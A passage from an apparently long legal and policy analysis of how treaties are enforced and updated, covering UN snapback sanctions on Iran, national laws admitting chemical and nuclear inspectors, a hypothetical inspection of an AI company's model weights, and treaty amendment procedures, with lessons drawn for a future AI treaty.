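| First IAEA report of non-compliance to the Council | April 1993 | February 2006 |
| First UN sanctions | October 2006, after a nuclear test | December 2006 |
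| Later sanctions | By 2017, bans on exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and a cap on oil imports | By 2010, curbs on arms, missiles, banks and shipping |
| Inspectors' access | None since 2009 | Wider from 2016, under a deal that lifted sanctions |
| UN expert monitoring | Ended by a Russian veto in 2024 | Renewal vetoed by Russia and China in 2026 |

In May 1993 the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT, and China abstained. China opposed sanctions, and the United States negotiated its own deal with North Korea in 1994. When that deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors, the IAEA Board reported it to the Council again, in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. It imposed them thirteen and a half years after the first report, when North Korea had already tested a nuclear bomb. China and Russia then voted for repeated rounds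 of sanctions until December 2017, but these neither stopped the weapons programme nor brought inspectors back permanently.

With Iran, the Council acted within eleven months. It demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and, when Iran did not, imposed sanctions from December 2006, but Iran kept enriching. The sanctions probably helped to bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, though American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks did more economic damage than the UN's. An offer to lift the sanctions finally widened inspectors' access, but lifting them created a new problem, because Russia or China could veto any attempt to reimpose them if Iran later broke the deal.

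### How snapback reversed the veto

The solution was snapback, the automatic return of lifted sanctions unless a vote is taken to keep them lifted. The Council included it in resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously in July 2015. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the text, which works in this order:

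1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. It does not need a finding by the IAEA.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification. If the state that complained reports that the problem is resolved, the process stops.
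4. If the Council has not adopted the resolution by midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, the old sanctions apply again.

Like reverse consensus at the WTO, this changes what happens when governments cannot agree:

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| A permanent member votes against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
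| Fewer than nine members vote in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Russia and China could not stop the process, because vetoing the resolution would have restored the sanctions. Any of the three Western permanent members could use its own veto to make sure the sanctions returned.

The power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and Britain (the E3) used it on 28 August. In their letter, the E3 (2025) wrote that each was "acting individually", so the notification could stand even if one of them had no right to make it. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, pointed out that the timing meant the process would end before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

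No other member offered a resolution, so South Korea, which held the presidency, put one to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and South Korea and one other member abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension. The thirtieth day was 27 September, and the E3 consider the sanctions back in force from midnight that night.

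### Why Russia and China deny that it took effect

Russia, China and Iran argue that the notification was invalid and so did not start the countdown. Sedehi (2026) sets out their three main grounds in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

The Iran nuclear deal had its own process for disputes, which ran from a joint commission to foreign ministers and an advisory board. It could take up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025). Britain, France and Germany began this process in 2020 but never completed it. The Council annexed the deal to resolution 2231, and Russia and China read the deal as requiring states to go through the dispute process first. Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification.

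The text favours Britain's reading, because paragraph 10 "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures and paragraph 11 starts the 30 days when the Council receives a notification. But the E3 have been inconsistent. Sedehi notes that they had earlier rejected Iran's reasons for cutting back its own commitments because Iran had not exhausted the same process.

Another ground is that the E3 had broken the deal themselves. They kept some of their own sanctions and, in Iran's view, failed to deliver the trade it was promised after the United States left in 2018. This complaint is serious politically but weaker in law, because the International Court of Justice has been wary of the idea that a state loses its rights through its own bad conduct, and Resolution 2231 contains no such condition. The E3 also never left the deal, unlike the United States, which tried to trigger snapback in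 2020 after leaving. Almost all the other Council members, including the E3, held then that the United States was no longer a participant.

Iran also accuses the E3 of bad faith for going ahead even though Iran had signed a new cooperation agreement with the IAEA on 9 September 2025, twelve days after the notification. The resolution left it to the complaining states to report whether the problem was resolved, and they wanted more than a signed agreement.

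If the notification was invalid, the whole resolution ended on 18 October, as the three governments wrote in a joint letter that day (Eghtesad Online, 2025). If it was valid, paragraph 9 kept the resolution in force. The resolution names nobody to decide whether a notification is valid. The E3 have the better reading, but they cannot make Russia or China accept it.

### Sanctions without anyone to enforce them

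Snapback kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but they can still block later decisions about enforcing them. The committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions includes all 15 Council members and decides by consensus, so a single objection from Russia or China can stop it from adding a company to the sanctions list or even agreeing an agenda. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the two governments opposed an American request to update the list in April and rejected the UN staff's candidates for the expert panel. In March they had blocked the Council's monthly programme of work because it included a briefing on the committee. The United States held the briefing anyway after winning a procedural vote by 11 to 2, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

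In September 2026 the Iran sanctions committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Britain's ambassador told the Council that all UN members had to apply the sanctions. Russia's ambassador said that Moscow would not allow their return "under any circumstances". A week later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel for a year, although 11 Council members supported it. The panel had formally existed since snapback, but the Council never approved its members (the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026)).

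The veto led to a General Assembly debate on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The Assembly can criticise a veto but cannot overturn it.

The United States attributes the obstruction to Russia's arms trade with Iran. Its ambassador accused Russia of buying ballistic missiles from Iran and supplying it with attack helicopters, both in violation of the sanctions, according to VOA. Russia denies that the sanctions exist. Russia's 2024 veto on North Korea fits the same pattern, since Russia was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine at the time. The United States, an accuser in both cases, has its own interest in this account, but a permanent member that trades with a sanctioned state clearly has a reason to remove the people who would report the trade.

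The sanctions still have some effect, because governments that accept snapback can use them as a legal basis for freezing assets and stopping arms shipments. France has raised the possibility of a monitoring team run by a few willing countries, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea. Such a team could publish evidence, but it would have no authority from the Council, and Russia and China could ignore it.

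Snapback has not reopened the bombed sites to inspectors. Resolution 2231 recorded Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. After the sanctions returned, Iran abandoned the cooperation agreement of 9 September. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the air strikes, which had already led Iran to restrict the inspectors. Still, when the Council received the IAEA's report in September 2026, it had already restored its sanctions and could not agree to add more.

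A future snapback clause could avoid some of these problems by specifying who rules on a disputed notification and by restarting the monitoring body automatically, with its members already appointed and its decisions made by majority vote. Russia and China accepted the 2015 clause when they wanted the deal, but they are unlikely to accept a new one that would stop them from obstructing it as they have obstructed the 2015 clause.

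### When the state to be inspected has a veto

All of these cases concerned states without a veto. Because the NPT exempts the five permanent members from full safeguards, the Council has never had to consider punishing one of them for refusing a nuclear inspection. If it did, the accused member could veto the sanctions. Changing the veto rule would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members must ratify.

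In theory, snapback could bypass the veto. If a permanent member agreed in advance to suspended sanctions against itself, any of the other four could later bring them into force. But the Council would first have to adopt those sanctions, and that member could veto them then. Even if it agreed, it could later obstruct the committee and the experts, as Russia and China have done for Iran.

Permanent members can also protect other states from Council action. China shielded North Korea from sanctions for years, and the United States has repeatedly vetoed resolutions against Israel.

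The United States and China have the leading AI companies, and both have a veto on the Security Council. If a treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, the Council could threaten a middle-sized country that refused an inspection, but not the two countries whose laboratories an AI agency's inspectors would most need to enter. Some other governments might refuse to join on those terms. An American or Chinese company could also put its data centres in a friendly state and count on its own government to veto any action against that state.

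If its five permanent members agreed, the Council could still be useful against a country outside the treaty that tried to build dangerous systems. Iraq shows how much inspectors can achieve when those members agree. Against a permanent member, a treaty would need penalties that the other parties could apply without a Council vote, such as cutting off access to chips, technology or markets.

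## Giving inspectors legal access inside a country

A treaty or a Security Council resolution binds governments, but many of the buildings that inspectors want to enter belong to companies. Most countries therefore need implementing legislation, a national statute that gives a treaty effect inside the country. Without such a statute, a guard at a chemical plant in Texas could legally turn away an OPCW team, even though the refusal might put the United States in breach of the treaty.

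### What the statute has to supply

Inspectors need a legal right to enter sites, because otherwise they would be trespassing. Companies must be required to keep records and report to their government, which cannot declare activities it does not know about. There must be penalties for obstructing inspections and for leaking the trade secrets that inspectors and officials see. Inspectors also need immunity from local courts, or a government could arrest them for an unwelcome report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they have roughly the same protection as diplomats, and only the OPCW's director general can waive it.

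Britain's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* provides most of this in twelve sections, and separate legislation covers immunities. The Act now implements the Additional Protocol that Britain brought into force on 31 December 2020, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Additional Protocol with the IAEA*. The regulator can order anyone to hand over information that Britain must give the IAEA. IAEA inspectors may enter, without a warrant, any place the protocol gives them access to, and a police officer may use reasonable force to help them. The Act gives inspectors no power beyond the protocol.

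Obstructing an inspector is a crime punishable by a fine. Lying to an inspector or leaking information about a business can bring up to two years in prison. It makes sense to punish leaks more severely than obstruction, because a leak can't be undone, while police can force entry if someone blocks an inspector.

### The American rule on inspections

An American statute has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court applied that rule to safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). On 11 September 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran it, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused because the inspector had no warrant.

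The safety statute allowed inspections without a warrant. The justices held, five to three, that this was unconstitutional because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. The government had argued that employers would hide violations while inspectors went to get a warrant. The majority expected most owners to consent, and noted that a judge could issue a warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector's return would still be a surprise.

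Such a warrant is easy to get because the agency only has to show that it chose the business under reasonable standards. It does not have to suspect a violation. Routine treaty inspections fit this rule well, since an international body can pick sites at random or by a published formula.

The justices kept an exception for "closely regulated" industries such as liquor and firearms, whose owners know when they enter the business that officials will inspect it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a stone quarry, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, and that a long history of regulation is not essential. But the exception has stayed small. In 2015 the justices counted only four industries in it (liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels.

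### How the United States admits chemical inspectors

Congress applied these rules to the OPCW in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials need a warrant, and the type of warrant depends on the type of inspection. A 2006 statute does the same for IAEA visits under the American Additional Protocol.

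| Inspection | Warrant if the owner refuses | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Routine chemical inspection | Administrative | The plant is open to inspection and the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Criminal | Probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act |
| IAEA visit under the Additional Protocol | Administrative | Specific evidence that a report is wrong, or selection under a neutral plan |

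Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day, and possibly a year in prison.

The criminal warrant could cause trouble in a challenge inspection. Even after the OPCW's Council let an accusation through, the accusing government would still have to persuade an American judge, and it may not want to supply the evidence if it is protecting a spy or a satellite. The convention allows for constitutional rules on searches. But Congress may have required more than the Constitution does, since the *Barlow's* majority accepted that specific evidence of a violation can support an administrative warrant, and the 2006 statute uses one even for suspicious cases. If so, the United States could not attribute all of the delay to its Constitution.

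Much of the Act protects companies. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies don't fear being fined for something unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors may not see financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. A company that believes an inspector stole a secret can sue the United States government, which has to disprove the claim once the company has made a plausible case. The government can then try to recover any damages it pays, and must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreigners responsible.

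That arrangement gives a company someone to sue even though inspectors themselves are immune. It also had political value. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that the need to protect American industry during inspections led to the compromises that got the bill through the Senate.

Two other provisions are much harder to reconcile with the treaty. The President may refuse an inspection of any American facility if it "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention allows managed access, but it does not allow a country to refuse a challenge inspection. No challenge inspection has taken place so far, so no president has had to choose between the statute and the treaty. A refusal would be lawful in an American court but would still breach the treaty under the *Wimbledon* ruling.

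Congress also forbade inspectors to send any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Companies worried that a foreign laboratory could work out a secret process from a sample. But the OPCW relies on approved laboratories in several countries so that no finding depends on one government's chemists. Under the Act, inspectors can analyse American samples only with their portable equipment or in American laboratories, and a state that had accused the United States would have little reason to trust the result. Any other government can cite both provisions to seek similar exceptions.

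### The nuclear exclusion

The American Additional Protocol has a broader exception. The United States agreed to apply the IAEA's model text except where this would give the agency access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to related places and information. According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* papers, this exclusion continues one in the 1977 voluntary offer.

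The 2006 statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, turns the exclusion into detailed prohibitions. No current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site of direct national security significance may be declared or inspected. Inspectors must have American escorts at all times. Before the IAEA may take environmental samples in the United States, the President must tell Congress that the sampling is needed to help the agency find undeclared nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons. Under the statute, "setting a good example" does not count as such help, so little besides trials of new techniques would qualify.

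The exclusion can apply to private companies. Under the DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, when a contractor reports that it must declare some of its work to the IAEA, the official in charge of its defence programme either assesses how to admit inspectors safely or requests the exclusion for that location.

The NPT's exemption for the United States makes this less hypocritical than it sounds. In the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol, Congress called American participation "completely voluntary" and said it was meant to encourage others. But the protocol is a poor model for a treaty meant to constrain the United States, because a government that alone decides what has national security significance can remove a site from inspection without breaking the agreement.

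### Can foreign officials make binding decisions?

American lawyers have also questioned whether Congress may carry out such treaties at all. The best-known test is *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her friend's unborn child. On at least 24 occasions she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox or doorknob, and the friend once burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison.

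All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. The majority first noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention is not self-executing, meaning that it creates duties for countries but has no force in American courts without a statute. The majority then read the 1998 Act narrowly, because punishing local assaults is normally a job for the fifty states and Congress had not clearly said that it wanted to take it over.

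That let the majority avoid a larger question. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court had said that if a treaty is valid, so is a statute that carries it out. Bond argued that this would let the federal government escape every limit on its powers by signing a treaty first. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito agreed that the treaty power could not support her conviction. Limits on the treaty power are less of a threat to an inspection law, because Congress can also regulate interstate commerce. Prosecutors had given up that argument in Bond's case. A statute on companies that sell AI across the country could rest on the commerce power, and would only need to state clearly what it covers.

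Another group of objections concerns the inspectors. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (Harvard Law Review, 2012) lists the parts of the Constitution that scholars have invoked against international bodies. One is the Appointments Clause, under which the President, the courts or heads of departments appoint the officers of the United States. John Yoo applied it to chemical weapons inspectors in *CWC and the Appointments Clause* (1998). As *Sovereignty Mismatch* summarises the argument, a treaty might violate the clause if it created a secretariat whose officials could oversee Americans.

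The 1998 Act largely answers Yoo's objection. The State Department authorises each inspection, an American judge issues any warrant, and federal agents accompany the inspectors. The inspectors look and report, but they cannot order the company to do anything. The objection would be much stronger against an agency that could.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans the pesticide methyl bromide except for uses that its members agree are critical. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for the following year, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They also decided that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full amount of new production, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*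 (2006), an environmental group argued before the federal appeals court in Washington that the members' decisions bound the agency.

The judges treated the ozone decisions as political commitments that governments enforce by negotiation, and held that they were not "law" that an American court could enforce. If they were law, the judges reasoned, Congress would either have handed lawmaking to an international body or have let others amend a treaty without the President and the Senate. They imagined that the United States, France and Germany signed a treaty to save fuel and later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, they wrote, would think that the later agreement had changed American law.

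The judges raised the constitutional problem as a reason to read the statute cautiously but did not decide it, so the ruling gives opponents of delegation only limited support. They also said such agreements are not the law of the land "without congressional action", which implies that Congress can give effect to a particular decision once it knows what the decision is. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the case did not settle whether the United States must obey the judgment of a tribunal it has agreed to accept.

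Supporters of delegation reply that courts have seldom struck down such arrangements. Yoo's own article quotes a statement that the Supreme Court has never held a treaty provision unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* reports that judges dismissed a challenge to the panels that review trade decisions under the North American Free Trade Agreement because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own. A Justice Department opinion, copied on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, rejects the claim that the Appointments Clause prevents the government from agreeing to binding arbitration.

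This record suggests that a cautious inspection statute would survive a constitutional challenge. It is weaker support for an agency that can give orders, because the judges in *Bond*, the ozone case and the trade case avoided the constitutional question.

### Germany: easier entry, stricter limits on power

German law makes it easier for inspectors to enter a company. In a 1971 case about a dry-cleaning firm, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitutional protection of the home also covers business premises. But officials may enter and inspect these premises during normal business hours without a judge's order if a statute sets out the purpose and scope of the visit. They need an order only to search for things the owner is hiding.

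Germany is stricter about what an international body may decide. Article 24 of its constitution, the Basic Law, lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by ordinary statute. Since 1974, the Federal Constitutional Court has limited these transfers. The organisation must protect basic rights to a standard broadly comparable with Germany's, and no transfer may touch the core of the constitution, which includes human dignity and democracy. The court also reserves the right to declare that a European body has exceeded the powers Germany gave it, as it did in 2020 over bond purchases by the European Central Bank.

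The court also enforces the procedure. In February 2020 it struck down the statute approving a new European patent court because parliament had not passed it by the two-thirds majority that the constitution requires for such changes in the European Union. Only about 35 members were present for the vote. Parliament passed it again with the required majority, and the patent court opened in 2023.

Germany already accepts inspections by Euratom, the European nuclear community, which has unusually strong powers. Its inspectors have access at all times to places, data and people concerned with nuclear material. If someone refuses them entry, the European Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. A drafter who doubts that national judges will act fast enough could copy this international warrant, but the states that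 accepted it had already agreed to a common court and body of law.

### China: secrecy laws that the government can lift

In China, the legal obstacles to inspections are statutes. No Chinese court can strike down a law or treaty as unconstitutional, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, ratifies important treaties and passes most laws. If the leadership wants inspectors to have access, it can change any rule that blocks them. China has admitted hundreds of OPCW teams, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force.

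Until the leadership decides, though, a Chinese company that cooperates takes a serious risk. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and lets officials decide what is secret. Sending secret material abroad without approval can be a crime. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official permission. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as one. Companies must also pass a government security assessment before exporting "important data", a category that officials can extend.

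A dispute over company audits shows that secrecy laws need not keep foreign inspectors out when a government has a strong enough reason to admit them. The United States requires its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors of every company listed on an American stock exchange. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities denied the regulator full access to audit files, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if this continued. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors then read complete files and questioned staff in Hong Kong, and in December the regulator reported full access for the first time.

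### An audit at a private AI company

Suppose a treaty lets inspectors test a company's model weights, read its training code and interview its staff. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has, in effect, copied the model. If the company is American and refuses, the precedents above suggest these answers:

| Demand | Could a statute meet it? | Constitutional argument still to win |
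|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit | Yes, with consent or an administrative warrant | Almost none |
| Entry without a warrant | Doubtful | That AI is a closely regulated industry |
| Visit after another state's accusation | Yes, with a warrant based on specific evidence | How much secret intelligence a judge may rely on |
| Tests of weights on the company's own computers | Yes | Whether the government owes compensation |
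| Reading training code | Yes, if the treaty expressly requires it | Whether the government owes compensation |
| Taking a copy of the weights abroad | Possibly, but Congress would probably refuse | That this is not a taking of property |
| Staff interviews | Yes, for most questions | None, if staff keep the right not to incriminate themselves |
| An agency's order to stop training | Only if an American official has to approve it | That Congress may give foreign officials such a power |

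The government could not easily show that AI is closely regulated, because Congress has not created a licensing system for AI companies like the rules for mines or gun dealers. A detailed licensing law could change that within a few years, since the justices consider how thorough regulation is rather than how old it is. Until then, needing a warrant would be a small burden, because inspectors who plan a visit weeks ahead can get one in time, and a judge can issue it without warning the company.

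Trade secrets affect whether the government must compensate companies more than whether inspectors can get access. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that the government must pay for it if it takes it. But a company that submits data in return for a licence, knowing how officials may use it, has no claim to compensation. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of having to pay by making inspection a condition of a licence to train or sell the largest models. It could also copy the 1998 Act and let companies sue the government over leaks. The government could then owe far more than it would for a chemical leak, because the weights of a leading model are worth much more than the recipe for one chemical.

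Congress would not let a vial of chemicals leave the country, so it would probably not agree to export model weights, a company's most valuable asset. That is a good reason to keep the weights where they are and let inspectors run their tests on the company's machines, taking away only the results. Even this would require a change in the law, because American export rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export, wherever it happens. The statute would have to exempt inspectors or license them in advance.

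The treaty's wording would determine whether inspectors could read training code. Both American inspection statutes exclude research data unless the treaty requires access to it, and training code is research data in the ordinary sense. Naming training code in the treaty would avoid the dispute that a vaguer term such as "relevant records" would invite.

The main legal barrier to interviews is often a confidentiality agreement the employee has signed. Britain's Act addresses a similar problem by letting people give information to the nuclear regulator despite any duty of secrecy. American law already bars trade-secret claims against employees for reporting suspected crimes in confidence to a government official, but it does not mention international inspectors, so Congress would have to add them. Employees could still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. The more violations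 a treaty turns into crimes, the more often they will refuse, unless prosecutors promise not to use the answers.

An order to stop training is the demand most likely to fail. After the ozone case, an American court would probably treat such an order as a political commitment. If Congress made all the agency's future orders binding in advance, it would invite the constitutional challenge that judges have so far avoided. A safer statute would have the agency report a danger and let an American official order the halt. The United States could then decline to act, but it would have to do so openly. In Germany, parliament could probably transfer the power under Article 24 if companies could appeal to an independent tribunal. In China, the government could order companies to obey.

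None of this would help if an exclusion written like the nuclear one covered the company's laboratories because it had military customers. A narrower clause could protect particular military uses and data while still letting inspectors test the underlying model.

Treaty drafters also have to consider how long states take to pass access laws. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998, and the OPCW first inspected a commercial American plant in May 2000. For three years, American diplomats asked other countries to accept inspections that American chemical companies did not yet have to allow. AI models change too quickly for a delay that long. A treaty could prevent it by requiring each state to pass its access law before it becomes a member and receives the benefits of membership.

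## Updating the rules and planning for withdrawal

A treaty on a fast-moving technology will soon need new rules. If states must consent to each change, the rules fall behind the technology, but without that requirement states can be bound by rules they never approved, and some may refuse to join for that reason. The table lists four existing procedures, starting with the one that leaves states the most control.

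| Procedure | Who has to agree | Can a state that disagrees stay out? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (charter of the UN shipping agency) | Two-thirds of members, by formal acceptance | Only by leaving | 9 and 17 years for two changes from the early 1990s |
| Tacit acceptance (shipping safety rules) | Two-thirds of those voting, then silence | Yes, by objecting | 18 to 24 months |
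| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote as a last resort | No | About a year from proposal |
| Simplified change (chemical weapons lists) | The Executive Council, then silence, or a vote if anyone objects | No | About a year from proposal if nobody objects |

### From ratification to silence: shipping treaties

An ordinary amendment needs formal acceptances, often after a vote in each country's parliament. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a change to its own charter in November 1991 that did not take effect until December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Governments also adopted amendments to the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none won enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Each needed acceptance by two-thirds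 of the parties, which was usually more governments than the treaty itself had needed to take effect.

The 1974 version of SOLAS made acceptance the default for amendments to most technical rules. Once a committee of governments adopts an amendment, it counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. i-law's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* reproduces these terms. A government that objects is not bound by the amendment, but other governments may then refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject, much as they can under aviation's opt-out standards. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for a year. Amendments to the treaty's main articles still need formal acceptance.

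Tacit acceptance has kept technical rules current for half a century, but it was challenged when governments tried to use it to introduce a carbon price. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard and charge ships for excess emissions. When members met that October to adopt it, the United States asked them to require formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties instead. The US called tacit acceptance a tactic to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal", according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Supporters replied that they had designed the framework with tacit acceptance in mind and that nobody had questioned it until that week.

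Members then voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year (DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*). On 4 December 2026 they ended another meeting without voting on the framework. They will negotiate a new text in April (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). That text weakens the earlier plan and would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

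The American objection has some merit. SOLAS lets technical rules take effect unless enough parties object, but it requires formal acceptance for changes to the treaty's core. A charge that pays into an international fund looks more like a new treaty than a revised engine standard. But a third of the parties could still have blocked the framework after its adoption. Lloyd's List reports that China voted in favour of the framework and appeared to favour formal acceptance the next day. AI rules could meet similar disputes, because the United States and China have the leading AI companies and may both want a formal say over any change that burdens them heavily.

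### Votes that bind the minority: the ozone treaty

Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows the parties to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, and no state can opt out of such an adjustment. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can decide by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision is "binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

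The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments, which took effect without any country ratifying them, changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

States accepted this partly because the power is narrow. The parties can vote to change the amount and timing of cuts, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Neither developing countries nor the rest can outvote the other group. A drafter could divide an AI treaty the same way, so that members can lower a numerical limit by vote but need ratification to regulate a new kind of activity.

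### Listing the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for ordinary amendments is stricter than most, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. But its lists of chemicals can change without ratification. Under *Article XV*, the OPCW's director general has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it passes. If a member objects, the change goes to the next conference of all members. An approved change binds all members after 180 days.

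Members have used this procedure to add chemicals only once, after the March 2018 attack in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent that was not yet listed.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director general's evaluation | 2 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends the change | 3 |
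| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects, five days before the deadline | 6 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts the change | 13 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director general notifies members | 14 |
| 7 June 2020 | Change takes effect | 20 |

With no objection, the same steps would have taken 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days. They took 600, so Russia's objection added eight months. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, explains that Russia had made its own proposal, which the Council rejected because the OPCW's staff thought one of its five parts did not qualify. Russia revised the proposal, and the conference adopted it by consensus, together with the one Russia had objected to. The delay may have been worthwhile, because it led to agreement from the country that Britain blamed for the attack.

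Inspections had to wait longer. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a laboratory already working with the new chemicals might not have had to declare itself until 2 October 2020, almost two years after the proposal. By then the list was incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that, Kelle notes, was on none of the lists, although its structure combined features of several chemicals that members had just added.

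The agent was still illegal, because the convention's ban, unlike its routine inspections, does not depend on the lists.

A compute threshold, which would apply a treaty to AI models trained with more than a set number of calculations, would go out of date faster. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall almost sixfold in the 20 months it took to list the Novichok agents. If a treaty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer could by then train an equally capable model with less than a fifth of that and stay outside the treaty. Even in the 12 months that an unopposed change takes, the computing needed would fall to about a third.

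Any procedure that gives governments several months to object is too slow to keep up with this. A treaty could instead let a new threshold apply provisionally from the day a technical panel proposes it, and lapse if members vote it down. It could also state the main duty in general terms, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. An outdated threshold would then weaken routine inspection, but it wouldn't make a dangerous model lawful.

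Members cannot use the convention's simplified procedure to change the rules for challenge inspections in Part X of the Verification Annex. They can use it to add a chemical without ratification, but not to widen inspectors' access. That division seems sensible for an AI treaty too, since governments are likely to fear new powers of entry more than new technical definitions.

### The United States and the Health Regulations

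In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on outbreaks that spread between countries. WHO members had adopted the amendments by consensus in 2024. They created a new category of "pandemic emergency" for the gravest threats, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). As with the shipping rules, amendments bind any state that does not reject them by the deadline, which in this case was 19 July 2025. Washington sent its refusal on 18 July, and Italy refused the same day.

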